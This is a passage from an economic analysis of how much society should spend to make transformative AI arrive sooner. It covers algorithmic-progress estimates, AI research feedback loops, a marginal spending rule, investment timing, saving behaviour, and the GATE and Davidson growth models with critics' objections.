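The lowest and highest estimates of algorithmic progress, combined with 4.5-fold annual growth in training computing power, imply that effective compute grows between about 7-fold and 45-fold a year. At those rates, doubling the size of a planned training run without changing the algorithms would put it only two to four months ahead of the trend. A larger run saves less time under the highest estimate because better algorithms would soon deliver the same improvement.

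Part of the disagreement may arise because some algorithms work well only in large models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals training computing power multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic efficiency and training computing power. Once efficiency is the larger of the two, a better algorithm adds nothing until the developer has more computing power. If AI development works anything like this, spending on researchers alone cannot replace spending on hardware.

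Hardware growth may run into shortages of power or capital, or outgrow the economy that pays for it. Developers are already cancelling projects after local opposition, including at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Such cancellations over the past three years total $85 billion.

By the formula, each doubling would save more time if hardware grew more slowly. If inputs grew only 1.5-fold a year, a lasting doubling would bring a distant date forward by 1.7 years instead of about half a year. But the shortages that slow hardware growth also make the doubling harder to buy. One company can still get more chips by outbidding its rivals, with little effect on the price. If all of them bid for more at once while factories and power stations are at capacity, much of the extra money will raise prices without moving the date.

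### What changes if AI does the research

A shortage of researchers matters less if AI can do their work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company's shift from chatbots that wrote short pieces of code in 2023–2025 to coding agents that write entire files. An OpenAI chart, reproduced on Willison's blog (2026), shows that the median researcher there spent almost nothing on coding agents in February 2026 and roughly $600 a day by late August. A developer that wants more of this labour can run more copies of the AI without hiring more people.

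Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues ask under what conditions this feedback loop could keep speeding up with no growth in staff or chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and it requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1.

The first quantity is the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort each roughly triple every year, so the ratio is 1. The second is how much capability improves when algorithms become more efficient. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, and find that a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points. The third is how much one extra ECI point raises research effort, which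 nobody has measured properly. For the product of the three to exceed 1, each point must raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

For a rough estimate of that last quantity, they compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Studies from the older model's time had found no clear gain in engineers' productivity, while Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold gain from using Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded, which puts the strength of the loop at about 0.56, a little over half of what self-sustaining acceleration needs.

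A fourfold gain is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say, because it is based on the engineers' own impressions and because research also needs experiments. The survey was also about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so its results don't quite correspond to the 16 points.

The 15% threshold is no firmer, since it assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. With their other numbers unchanged, different estimates of that growth give different thresholds:

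| Growth of algorithmic efficiency | Research gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold a year | 42% |
| 2.5-fold a year | 18% |
| Threefold a year | 15% |
| Tenfold a year | 7% |

At tenfold growth, even today's 9% would be enough. That result depends on both the highest estimate of algorithmic progress and the engineers' generous estimate of their own productivity. A METR survey of technical workers found that productivity rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2, and even a doubling is only about 4% a point. Research effort may also have started to grow faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. On balance, the evidence so far is against a self-sustaining loop, but by a smaller margin than the comparison of 9% with 15% alone suggests.

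The 9% is also an average over a period when AI's contribution was rising. In tests of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview made a better choice than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the 2025 Claude models. The most recent gain could therefore be well above the average. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and write that they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

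### What a feedback loop does to the price of time

Even a loop that can't sustain itself amplifies other improvements. If the loop's strength is 0.56, an initial gain in algorithms leads to a second gain 0.56 times as large, then a third 0.56 times as large as the second, and so on. Together, these gains add up to about 2.3 times the initial one.

The loop amplifies the ordinary growth of staff and chips as well as the effect of extra spending, so arrival comes sooner with or without that spending. A lasting doubling of staff and chips still brings a distant date forward by about ln 2/*κ*, not 2.3 times that. In Gan's formula, too, *φ*(*F*) can rise arbitrarily steeply without changing the relationship between the old date and the new one.

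If the loop becomes self-sustaining, extra spending can save more time before that point than after it. Suppose extra spending brings the start of the acceleration forward by six months. If later milestones follow within a year or so, they also come about six months sooner, and further spending can save little more time.

Bottlenecks could stop the loop well before then. Epoch AI estimates that experiments and other work outside final training runs took 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 (You 2025, cited by Cunningham and colleagues). A thousand extra AI researchers would have to share the same chips for their experiments. The only attempt to estimate whether extra labour can make up for a lack of experiments was inconclusive.

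AI may also run out of the problems it is good at. Suppose a training run consists of two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI reduced the computing power that process needs to zero, the whole run would still need half as much as before. Progress would jump and then stall, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples, in response to the common observation that agents so far collect only the low-hanging fruit.

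A METR test supports this. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster. According to the news site The Decoder, people needed roughly 16 hours for each 1% of speedup, and spent most of that time on ideas that failed. METR then had six AI models try to improve an already highly optimised version, with up to $10,000 of computing power to spend, and they contributed little. People had already found the easy improvements, which made further progress hard, but frontier laboratories are in much the same position.

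Success at such tasks would not guarantee that transformative AI arrives earlier. Training speed is easy to measure, so an agent can try thousands of changes and keep the ones that work. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think narrow skills of this kind are more likely to accelerate in the near term than the broad abilities that raise economic output. A developer could pay for a much faster loop and get excellent code optimisers years before it had a system that could do most people's jobs.

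## Why a large expected value does not settle how much to spend

Each further month of earlier arrival costs more than the last, so at some point another month is not worth the money. People often argue for very large AI budgets without accounting for this. They multiply the value of AGI by the chance of getting it, and conclude from the enormous result that enormous spending to get it sooner must be rational.

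Masayoshi Son, who runs SoftBank, a Japanese group that has invested $34.6 billion in OpenAI, seems to justify heavy spending on AI by the size of the payoff he expects. *‘Those who condemn AI are themselves spitting upward’* (Ono, 2026) reports that he expects AI-related industries to replace about 20% of world output by 2040 and the build-out to take almost $5 trillion a year. The Next Web's *Masayoshi Son says AI will cost $5tn a year by 2040* quotes him calling this sum "a rounding error" if AI revenue reaches that share, and notes that he didn't explain how he calculated it. If the world economy stayed at today's size, the sum would be nearly a quarter of that revenue. According to TelecomTalk's *Expect Artificial Super Intelligence by 2035, Says SoftBank CEO*, he had earlier called $9 trillion of cumulative investment "maybe too small", because superintelligence could earn $4 trillion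 a year in profit.

Son defended AI investment as profitable but did not estimate what an earlier arrival would be worth. Potlogea and Ho apply the argument to arrival dates, suggesting that the $50 trillion wage bill could justify huge investments now to make full automation arrive sooner.

### Total value and the next trillion

Most of AI's benefits would arrive without the next trillion dollars of spending. With *θ* = 2 and 30% growth after arrival, getting AI in ten years instead of never is worth about 15 years of consumption, or $1,500 trillion with world consumption rounded to $100 trillion a year. Even a 10% chance of this has an expected value of $150 trillion, which is more than the cost of a $100 trillion programme. But if the programme only made AI arrive a week sooner, its benefit would be worth about $1.1 trillion.

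### A rule for the best total outlay

We can combine the value of a year with the price of time to find where spending should stop. The rule below, like the formula for *V*, is this report's own illustration.

If research inputs already grow at *κ* a year, doubling them at every date brings a distant arrival forward by ln 2/*κ* years, so multiplying them by *m* brings it forward by ln *m*/*κ*. Let *P* be the total outlay in present value, in trillions of dollars. If inputs rise in proportion to *P*, the arrival date is:

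*T* = *T*₁ − ln(*P*)/*κ*

Here *T*₁ is the arrival date with an outlay of $1 trillion. The derivative of *T* with respect to *P* is −1/(*κP*), so one more trillion dollars saves about 1/(*κP*) years, which are worth *V*/(*κP*). Spending should rise until the last dollar buys exactly one dollar's worth of time:

*P* = *V*/*κ*

The derivation needs several assumptions:

- Doubling the outlay doubles the inputs, so extra demand doesn't push up salaries or the price of chips.
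- Arrival is far enough away for the logarithm to be a good approximation.
- *V* stays the same as the date moves.
- Every dollar costs people one dollar of today's consumption, however many they have already given up.
- Finishing early saves none of the outlay.
- AI is certain to arrive and does no harm, and whoever decides on the spending counts everyone's benefits.

With *V* at 0.59 years of consumption, arrival one year earlier is worth $59 trillion. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, which corresponds to a *κ* of about 1, so the best outlay is $59 trillion. If inputs grow fivefold a year, as the highest estimates for training runs suggest, *κ* is 1.6 and the best outlay falls to about $37 trillion, because waiting achieves more without extra spending. Both growth rates partly reflect rising budgets, so growth without extra effort is probably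 slower, which would make *P* larger.

The next table shows the rule at work. It starts from an invented outlay of $5 trillion, with *κ* at 1.

| Outlay rises | Extra cost | Time saved | Value of that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| from $5 trillion to $10 trillion | $5 trillion | 8.3 months | $41 trillion |
| from $10 trillion to $20 trillion | $10 trillion | 8.3 months | $41 trillion |
| from $20 trillion to $40 trillion | $20 trillion | 8.3 months | $41 trillion |
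| from $40 trillion to $80 trillion | $40 trillion | 8.3 months | $41 trillion |
| from $80 trillion to $160 trillion | $80 trillion | 8.3 months | $41 trillion |

Increasing spending from $40 trillion to $59 trillion gains about $4 trillion after costs, but increasing it further to $80 trillion loses about $3 trillion, so the whole increase roughly breaks even.

Raising spending from $5 trillion to $59 trillion makes AI arrive about two and a half years sooner. The earlier arrival is worth $146 trillion, or roughly a tenth of the total value of AI. The smaller budget would have produced the other nine tenths.

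The total value of AI still affects how much to spend, because in this model a one-year change in AI's arrival date is worth a fixed fraction *a* of that total, here 4%. The best outlay is therefore *a*/*κ* of the total. If *κ* is 1, people should spend 4% of what AI is worth to them on getting it, so treating the whole expected value as a reasonable budget overstates the best outlay by a factor of 25.

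### How the answer changes

Utility curvature matters as much here as it did for *V*. The table gives the best outlay in trillions of dollars:

| *θ* | *G* = 30%, *κ* = 1 | *G* = 30%, *κ* = 1.6 | *G* = 3%, *κ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,150 | 720 | 41 |
| 1.5 | 122 | 76 | 21 |
| 2 | 59 | 37 | 13 |
| 3 | 25 | 15 | 7 |

The top left figure is more than eleven years of world consumption, which nobody could pay in the ten years before arrival. At that scale, it is wrong to assume that each dollar given up reduces welfare by the same amount. That assumption is much closer to true for the $59 trillion in the third row, which would come to $7.8 trillion a year, or about 8% of present consumption, if spread evenly over ten years and discounted at 6%. With *θ* at 2, giving up that much means the last dollar reduces welfare about 18% more than the first, so the true optimum is somewhat lower.

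Suppose also that the current approach to AI has a probability *p* of ever working, and that the money buys nothing if it fails. The last dollar then buys *p* times as much expected time, so the rule becomes *P* = *pV*/*κ*. A 10% chance reduces $59 trillion to $5.9 trillion, and a 1% chance reduces it to $590 billion. This assumes that people must commit all the money before they learn whether the approach works.

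Construction delays could weaken the case for spending even if the approach does work. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in the scale of computing adds about a year between starting a project and deploying the result. The rule assumes that money turns into computing power without delay, and its results depend heavily on that assumption. When *κ* is 1, spending ten times as much saves 2.3 years. If the whole programme also takes a year longer to build, the net saving is 1.3 years and the best outlay falls from $59 trillion to about $33 trillion. When *κ* is 1.6, it falls from $37 trillion to about $11 trillion. Epoch AI's figure is a best guess, and these reductions are probably too big because developers can start small projects while they wait for large ones.

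### If the money decides whether AI arrives

The argument from total value is much stronger if AI would never arrive without the spending. Using the numbers above, a one-percentage-point increase in the chance that AI ever arrives would be worth about $15 trillion.

A long delay would lose most of the value of AI. If a collapse in investment would postpone AI from year 10 to year 30, preventing the collapse would be worth about $800 trillion, more than half of the total. Someone who thinks that a fall in spending now would delay AI by decades can therefore justify a much larger budget than the rule allows. But they need to argue for that forecast separately, because the large value of AGI is not evidence for it. It also seems unlikely that the last trillion dollars of an already enormous budget would make the difference between success and a delay of decades.

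### Worth doing now, worth more later

A project can be worth more than it costs and still be worth delaying. Barzel's *Optimal timing of innovations* (1968) makes this argument about inventions, and Haddock's *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing* explains it with an example about farmland.

A farmer in the East has equipment and labour that earn 200 a year. On an empty plot in the West, the same resources would earn 150 this year (year zero) and 10 more each year as the local population grows, reaching 200 in year five. With a discount rate of 10%, moving immediately is worth 550 more than staying in the East forever, so the move passes a simple cost-benefit test. But waiting until year five to move is worth 683 more than staying forever, because the farmer avoids the five years when the West earns less than the East and still gets every year when it earns more.

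If the land belongs to whoever settles it first, nobody can wait for year five. Someone will accept one slightly poor year to claim the plot, someone else will accept two, and so on. In Haddock's version, this continues until a farmer settles ten years before the best date, when the early losses equal the later gains. The land then adds nothing to the economy's total wealth.

In such a race, total spending rises to match total value. So the argument from expected value can fairly describe what competitors do, even when society would gain if they spent less. Kitch, in *The Nature and Function of the Patent System*, reports Barzel's remedy, which was to grant or auction the exclusive right to develop a technology so that its owner could choose the timing. Duffy (2004), in *Rethinking the Prospect Theory of Patents*, sees patent races more favorably because they limit monopoly profits and leave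 more of the benefit to consumers.

Falling costs have the same effect as rising returns, since both increase the net benefit of a project that starts later. In *Why wait?*, Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) find the same general rule in economics, evolutionary biology and machine learning: wait while the reward grows faster than the discount rate, and act when the two rates become equal. If a reward starts at zero and grows by the same amount every year, its growth rate is 100% after one year, 10% after ten and 5% after twenty. Someone with a 5% discount rate should therefore collect it in year twenty.

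Waiting can also be worthwhile because it gives people time to learn more before they make an irreversible commitment. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) studies this benefit. The condition above applies even if people have nothing left to learn.

### Waiting for cheaper chips

Suppose a computing project costs $80 billion today, and its benefits are worth $100 billion at the time it starts, whenever that is. Its cost falls by 25% a year as chips get cheaper, and the discount rate is 5%. In billions of dollars:

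| Start after | Cost then | Net benefit then | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 80.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 2 years | 45.0 | 55.0 | 49.9 |
| 4 years | 25.3 | 74.7 | 61.4 |
| 5 years | 19.0 | 81.0 | 63.5 |
| 6 years | 14.2 | 85.8 | 64.0 |
| 7 years | 10.7 | 89.3 | 63.5 |

Starting now would earn $20 billion, but waiting six years is worth more than three times as much. The net benefit grows by 5.9% between years five and six, just above the discount rate, but by only 4.2% the following year. Growth slows because, although chips keep getting cheaper at the same percentage rate, there is little cost left to save by year six.

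Epoch AI has applied similar reasoning to the length of training runs. A developer that fixes its hardware and algorithms when training starts can do better by waiting for improved ones, as long as enough time remains to use them. If those improvements multiply effective compute by 2.7 each year and the model must be ready by a set date, the developer gets the most effective compute by training for about one year.

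Larger benefits weaken the case for waiting. If the $80 billion project produced benefits worth $1 trillion, starting now would be worth $920 billion and waiting a year would be worth $895 billion. Transformative AI looks more like this version of the project. With the same prices and discount rate, postponing the whole programme by a year would save about 29% of its present cost. If that also postponed arrival by a year, at a loss of $59 trillion, the programme would have to cost more than $200 trillion for the savings to exceed the loss.

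A large expected value doesn't imply that people should buy everything at once. In Gan's model, a developer that does no research for the first 12 months of an 18-month path finishes only 5.2 months late, because its computing power keeps growing during the pause. For a date ten years away, with *κ* at 1 and a returns exponent of 0.5, the same formula implies that skipping the first year of research delays arrival by about three days. Avoiding that delay is worth roughly $500 billion, but people would pay $7.8 trillion for it if they spread the $59 trillion evenly.

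The formula *P* = *V*/*κ* gives the best total for a given schedule of spending, but spending evenly over time can be a very bad schedule. Each chip does more good if a developer uses it early. However, if a dollar buys 2.7 times as much computing power each year as it did the year before, the same money does more good if the developer spends most of it late.

This argument for waiting assumes that inputs will grow regardless of what is spent today. But if nobody bought chips this year, manufacturers would have less reason to build the factories that make next year's chips cheaper. To the extent that today's spending causes the growth in inputs, it brings transformative AI forward by much more than three days.

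### How much spending can pass the test

Even by the stricter test, the best outlay for society as a whole is very large. Ten years of spending at the largest technology firms' 2025 rate would have a present value of about $2.3 trillion. The best outlay is about 25 times that amount with explosive growth, and nearly six times if growth rises only from 2% to 3%. With explosive growth but only a 10% chance that the approach works, it is still more than twice the $2.3 trillion.

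The largest estimate comes from a model that applies the marginal test properly. *GATE* includes a social planner who chooses investment to maximise the present value of consumption, so each dollar invested has to produce at least as much value later as it would if people consumed it now. In the default simulation, the planner invests 24% of world output in AI in 2025, which is where the $25 trillion figure comes from. Potlogea and Ho then had the planner count less of the wider benefits of research, and added a 50% chance that AI could never automate more than 30% of tasks. The first change alone hardly affected investment in 2025, but the two together reduced it to about 15% of world output.

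I wouldn't put much weight on either percentage, because in the default simulation the world economy also grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely. A planner who expects such quick returns will invest a great deal. They treat the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, and they weigh it against the harms AI might cause.

None of these figures shows how much a private company should spend. If investors capture 10% of the value, the rule implies that they should spend only a tenth of what society should.

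## How growth and AI spending determine each other

The rule *P* = *V*/*κ* treats the growth of the economy and of research inputs as fixed, but both depend on how much people spend on AI. Once AI adds to output, a richer economy can buy more chips and research, which speed up AI further. But people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and AI spending has to be funded from saving.

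### Why expected riches make people save less

If the world always spends 1% of its output on AI, that spending doubles in 23 years when output grows by 3% a year, and in under four years when output grows by 20% a year.

The effect on saving works through the interest rate. The Ramsey rule gives the rate at which a dollar loses worth each year, and savers will lend only if the interest rate *r* makes up for that loss:

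*r* = *ρ* + *θ* × growth

With *ρ* at 3% and *θ* at 1.5, savers demand a return of 6% a year when consumption grows by 2% a year, and 48% when it grows by 30%.

An AI project that needs investors' money then has to earn about 48% a year too. A company that borrowed $100 billion would owe roughly $150 billion after one year. Chips also wear out and go out of date. If they lose 30% of their capacity each year, as in *GATE*, they have to earn about 78% of their purchase price in a year, after subtracting running costs, compared with about 36% in an economy that grows by 2%.

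An expected boom raises the return that long projects must earn, even when the boom is years away. Suppose consumption grows at 2% a year for ten years and then at 30%. A dollar invested today in a project that pays out in year 15 must return about $20, compared with $2.46 without the boom. Long-term interest rates should therefore rise as soon as lenders expect a boom, which is why economists look for signs of that expectation in bond yields.

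This doesn't mean that people will necessarily save less. A household that expects AI to make it rich whatever it does would like to borrow and spend now. But if the riches come from the investment itself, the high return is also a reason to save. The simplest case is an economy in which all income comes from machines that earn a constant 48% a year. The Ramsey rule then determines how fast people choose to grow, and so how much of their income they save. With *ρ* at 3%:

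| *θ* | Share of income saved | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 45% |
| 1.5 | 63% | 30% |
| 2 | 47% | 22.5% |
| 3 | 31% | 15% |

If the machines earned only 6%, people with *θ* = 1.5 would save a third of their income. The higher return nearly doubles that share, even though they expect to become rich much faster. But curvature caps saving at 1/*θ* of income, however high the return. If *θ* is 2, people never save more than half.

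A social planner is in this second position, because the planner knows that the boom will come only if someone pays for it.

### From dollars to effective compute

*GATE*, Epoch AI's model, lets such a planner choose AI investment year by year. Its first part converts dollars into effective compute, *C*, which changes over time as follows:

d*C*/d*t* = (growth rate of *S*) × *C* − 0.3*C* + *IHS*

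- *S* is software efficiency, or how much useful work each computation does compared with the start of 2025.
- *H* is hardware efficiency, the number of computations a year that a dollar's worth of chips can perform.
- *I* is the yearly purchase of new chips at their ordinary price.
- The middle term is the 30% of capacity lost each year.

Better software makes every existing chip more useful, while better hardware helps only when someone buys new chips.

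Both kinds of efficiency improve through research. For software, with *R* as yearly spending on research, the growth rate is:

growth rate of *S* = constant × *S*^(−0.32) × *R*^0.14

Ten times as much research spending makes software improve only 38% faster. Each doubling of efficiency also slows further improvement by about 20%, because the remaining ideas are harder to find. In the long run, software efficiency can grow at only about 44% of the rate at which research spending grows. If research spending and the economy both grow at 3% a year, software progress eventually slows from 70% a year at the start of the simulation to 1.3%. If both grow at 23%, it slows to 10%.

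New chips also cost more when everyone wants them quickly. A chip factory takes about two years to build, and its specialised equipment is hard to produce faster. In the model, these adjustment costs rise with the fourth power of the speed of expansion. The formula, with the default settings, gives these costs:

| Yearly purchases compared with the existing stock | Average cost (normal price = 1) | Cost of the last chip |
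|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 3.8 | 8 |
| 100% | 10 | 27 |
| 200% | 39 | 125 |

The planner spends $25 trillion on AI in 2025, in a simulation that starts from hardware spending of $200 billion a year. If the whole $25 trillion went to hardware, spending would be 125 times as high but would buy only about four to seven times as many new chips, depending on the size of the existing stock. The rest would go on higher costs. Spending is so high partly because, in the model, expanding quickly is extremely expensive and the planner still considers it worth paying for.

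### From effective compute to automated tasks

The second part of the model determines how much work AI can do. The simulation starts with 10% of the economy's tasks already automated. AI automates the rest in order of difficulty as the effective compute used to train the largest model increases. Full automation takes about 10^36.5 operations, based on comparisons with the human brain and with evolution, but users can choose any requirement between 10^33 and 10^41. The largest training run at the start of the simulation used 5 × 10^25 operations.

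Automation beyond the first 10% of tasks begins only once compute passes a threshold. The FLOP gap is the number of tenfold increases in compute between that threshold and full automation (a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation). The default is about six, so each tenfold increase automates about another 15% of all tasks. Running a model for longer can partly replace training. A model that can use up to 100,000 times its usual compute on a hard task can do what would otherwise take about 300 times as much training.

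Training determines which tasks AI can do, and how much of each task it does depends on the computing power left to run it. The planner therefore has to divide the chips between training a better AI system and running more copies of the current one. In the model, the number of "digital workers" on a task is the computing power assigned to it divided by the amount needed to match one person. That amount is a billion times as large for the hardest tasks as for the easiest.

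### From automated tasks to output

Output depends on labour, *N*, and on other capital, *K*, such as buildings and machines:

*Y* = constant × *N*^0.65 × *K*^0.35

*N* combines the work that people and AI do on all tasks. If *x* is the amount of work on each task, then:

*N* = (average of *x*^*z*)^(1/*z*), with *z* = −0.65

Because *z* is negative, tasks are complements, and a shortage in one holds back the whole economy. Economists call this a Baumol effect. A hospital with unlimited computer diagnosis still needs nurses, so its output grows slowly as long as nurses are scarce.

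Suppose AI does as much as anyone could want of every automated task, and all human workers move to the remaining ones. If *f* is the automated share, *N* is then proportional to (1 − *f*)^(−2.54), so automating the last few tasks raises *N* far more than automating the first few. Compared with its level when *f* is 10%, *N* is 89% higher at 30%, 4.4 times as large at 50%, and about 260 times as large at 90%.

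This formula helps explain the result that Potlogea and Ho found most surprising. In their default simulation, growth exceeds 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks, although growth above 30% requires AI to automate roughly 50% to 70% of them. Much of the explanation is how fast *f* rises, though Potlogea and Ho conclude that Baumol effects are weaker than people think. At the starting rates of hardware and software progress, effective compute per dollar grows about 2.6-fold a year. Once training has passed the threshold, that growth automates about another 6% of all tasks each year, even if spending stays the same. Going from 30% to 36% raises *N* by 26%. Output then rises by about 16% if the stock of buildings and machines stays fixed, and by 26% if it grows as fast as *N*.

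A sceptic can therefore accept the production function but reject the growth rates, by doubting that AI would automate 6% of tasks a year. Nobody has measured that speed. It follows from the assumed size of the FLOP gap and an assumed linear relationship between the logarithm of compute and the share of tasks automated.

### What the planner chooses

Each year, the planner divides output between consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and other capital. The aim is to maximise:

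∫ exp(−(*ρ* − *n*)*t*) × (*c*^(1−*θ*) − 1)/(1 − *θ*) d*t*

Here *c* is consumption per person and *n* is population growth, which is 0.25% a year. By default, *ρ* is 5% and *θ* is 1.45. If consumption grew by 30% a year, the Ramsey rule would require a return of 48.5%, almost the same as in the earlier example.

To support its choice of curvature, *GATE* cites a review of 1,429 estimates of how readily American households shift consumption over time. Their average corresponds to a *θ* of about 1.7. The model's default is somewhat lower because people in richer countries seem more willing to shift consumption, and the model's economy becomes very rich. Estimates of *θ* from financial markets are much higher and would make the planner invest less.

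The 5% for impatience is harder to justify. The paper takes it from the discount rates governments use, which normally include an allowance for growth already, and the model then adds another. True impatience is probably lower, which would make the planner invest even more than 24% of output.

That is already close to all of the world's gross saving, which is about 27% of world output and also has to pay for houses, roads, factories and repairs. A real government trying to follow the planner would have to cut consumption sharply or stop most other investment.

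The planner also gets more from investing as automation spreads. An ordinary economy can build more machines but cannot quickly add workers, so each additional machine eventually adds less output. When AI can do all tasks, adding chips also adds labor. Output then grows roughly in proportion to investment, as in the simple economy of the saving table, and the return on investment can stay high for a long time. The model leaves out productivity growth from research in other fields. Including it could make growth accelerate without limit, which would make the planner's problem very hard to solve.

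The model's 23% growth in 2027 depends on the world investing as the planner does. The world invested far less than the planner's $25 trillion in 2025, so low growth in 2027 would not refute the model. Evidence that investing $25 trillion couldn't produce 23% growth would be much more damaging, and Potlogea and Ho themselves doubt that growth figure.

### What the add-ons can and cannot explain

Potlogea and Ho tried to make the simulation more realistic with three optional additions.

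The first add-on covers spillovers, the benefits of research that go to people who didn't pay for it. A planner counts these benefits but a company mostly doesn't, so the add-on makes the planner underestimate what research achieves. The planner makes a complete plan based on this underestimate and follows it, even as research proves more productive than expected.

The add-on's tiny effect on investment in 2025 is weak evidence that spillovers don't explain low investment. As the paper describes it, the add-on divides research spending by a chosen number, 10 in this test, before the planner judges its effect. Because the exponent on research spending is only 0.14, the apparent effect falls by just 28%. The add-on also doesn't apply to chips. The planner still counts all of automation's benefits to customers and the rest of society, while a real investor counts only what the developer can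 charge for.

The second add-on makes the planner unsure how far automation can go. The planner starts with several possible automation curves, which are identical at first and then level off at different points. Each time training passes one of those points, the planner sees whether automation has leveled off and drops the curves that no longer fit.

With both of these add-ons, the planner still invests about 15% of world output instead of 24%. This is not surprising, because even in the bad case, where automation stops at 30% of tasks, AI triples its starting share of tasks, which nearly doubles *N*. Many doubtful investors presumably have something worse in mind, such as systems that never become reliable enough to replace many workers.

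The third add-on prevents workers from changing tasks, so people whose work AI takes over produce nothing elsewhere. In the earlier example, raising automation from 30% to 36% then increases *N* by 15% instead of 26%. With all three add-ons, the economy grows by 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, about as fast as the fastest-growing East Asian economies of the twentieth century. Growth still exceeds 30% a year around full automation.

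That leaves most of the gap between the model and actual investment unexplained. Besides investors' possible doubts about regulation, taxes and robotics, Potlogea and Ho suggest psychological reasons. People may avoid bets whose odds they can't estimate, assume that the future will resemble the past, or copy other investors. The simulations don't test any of these explanations, or the possibility that the model greatly overstates what money could achieve in a few years, which seems at least as likely.

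### Objections to the model

The strongest doubts concern the first few years. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025), a podcast episode about the model, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin both put the chance of growth above 20% in 2027 at about one in a thousand. Benzell supposes that AI could take over about a quarter of work without new physical equipment. He argues that AI would have to automate all of that quarter by 2027 for growth to get close to 20%. The rest of the work, such as mining by hand, needs machines that nobody has built. Fradkin points out that the world still hasn't replaced its petrol cars with electric ones, and that building robots on a large scale looks about as hard.

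Fradkin and Benzell also tried the model's public version. When Fradkin reduced the FLOP gap from 55% to 40% of the distance to full automation, the boom began in 2028 instead of 2027. Benzell chose the most pessimistic AI settings the website allowed and still got growth of about 10% in 2030. He argues that a model meant for comparing scenarios should include some without a boom.

Epoch AI states in the documentation that the results are not its forecasts. They show what follows from a set of assumptions, and the general patterns are more reliable than the numbers. This is a fair answer to complaints about the exact date of a boom, but a weaker defense of the claim that the world invests too little. The planner invests so heavily in 2025 partly to get the fast growth of the next few years, so anyone who thinks such fast growth is impossible should also expect the best investment for 2025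 to be lower.

Potlogea and Ho reply that critics criticize the model for opposite reasons. Some say it ignores slow adoption and the difficulty of building robots. Others say it is too cautious, because it rules out AI that rapidly improves its own software while the economy grows slowly. However, errors in opposite directions may not cancel out, because slow robot production would reduce growth mainly in the early years, which matter most for investment now, while faster productivity growth from AI research would probably add most later.

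Benzell mainly objects to how the model determines saving. One imaginary household represents the whole world, and its preferences set the saving rate. In reality, AI would move income from workers to owners of capital, and total saving would depend on how much those owners spend. Governments also affect saving when they run deficits or pay for large research programmes. Benzell would let users set the saving rate directly. This would make it easier to simulate what countries might actually do, but the model could no longer calculate how much they should invest.

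Unlike real developers, the planner also avoids wasting computing power on training similar AI models. The share of tasks that AI can do depends on the best single model, so training several similar ones adds little. Benzell notes that about five leading laboratories train similar models, so he would divide the computing power for training by five. Because computing power in the economic model grows by powers of ten, he thinks this change might delay the results by only about a year.

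The economist Ben Golub reviewed the model for Epoch AI and recommended publishing it. He especially praised its treatment of hardware and software, but thought that holding *z* constant could make its predictions fragile, because the relationship between people and AI may change as AI improves. An AI system that does routine work for an experienced lawyer makes the lawyer more productive, but a better one might supervise the lawyer or do the whole job. New tasks for people may also appear, such as taking part in trials of AI-designed drugs. *GATE* acknowledges both points as limitations.

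Golub also disliked the idea that an economy can "accumulate" digital workers. People can switch running copies of a model on or off at any moment, so they accumulate chips and algorithms instead. The paper calls the phrase a metaphor and uses it because AI, unlike earlier machines, could eventually replace people in every task. The disagreement is mostly about wording, since the equations already treat chips and software as the things that grow.

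The model has no taxes or subsidies, though Golub thinks these would be easy to add. It also leaves out harms such as loss of control of weapons and political instability, most of which developers don't pay for. He therefore thinks it isn't obvious that the world does too little AI research. The spillover add-on moves investment in only one direction because it covers benefits to other people but no harms.

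### A model with fixed spending rules

In Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model, AI spending follows rules that the user sets, rather than being chosen by a planner. Spending grows at one rate until AI has visibly begun to automate work, then at a faster rate until it reaches a ceiling. Much of the rest of the model is similar to *GATE*, because *GATE* took the FLOP gap and several of its estimates from Davidson.

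Fixed rules remove the saving effect. If people in Davidson's model expected to be a hundred times richer in ten years, spending would follow the same path as before, and interest rates would not have to rise to attract savings. But a user can start from what companies actually spend and ask when AI would arrive if that amount grew by a given percentage each year. This makes the model better suited to forecasting, while a model with a planner is more useful for judging whether spending is too low.

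The rule for spending matters most in the early years, when raising the share of output spent on AI adds much more money than economic growth does. Suppose the world spent 1% of its output on AI and compute rose in proportion to spending. With the default FLOP gap, raising the share to 24% would automate about another 21% of tasks once training had passed the threshold. Keeping the share at 1% while the economy grew by 20% a year for five years would automate only about another 6%. But the share can't rise above 100%, and curvature keeps it well below that. Once it stops rising, further increases in spending have to come from growth.

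### A model with slower growth

*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* presents DICE-AI, which adds an AI sector to a well-known model of the economy and the climate. It also has a planner, but neither computing power nor a date of arrival. AI becomes more useful gradually as investment builds up. Total output is:

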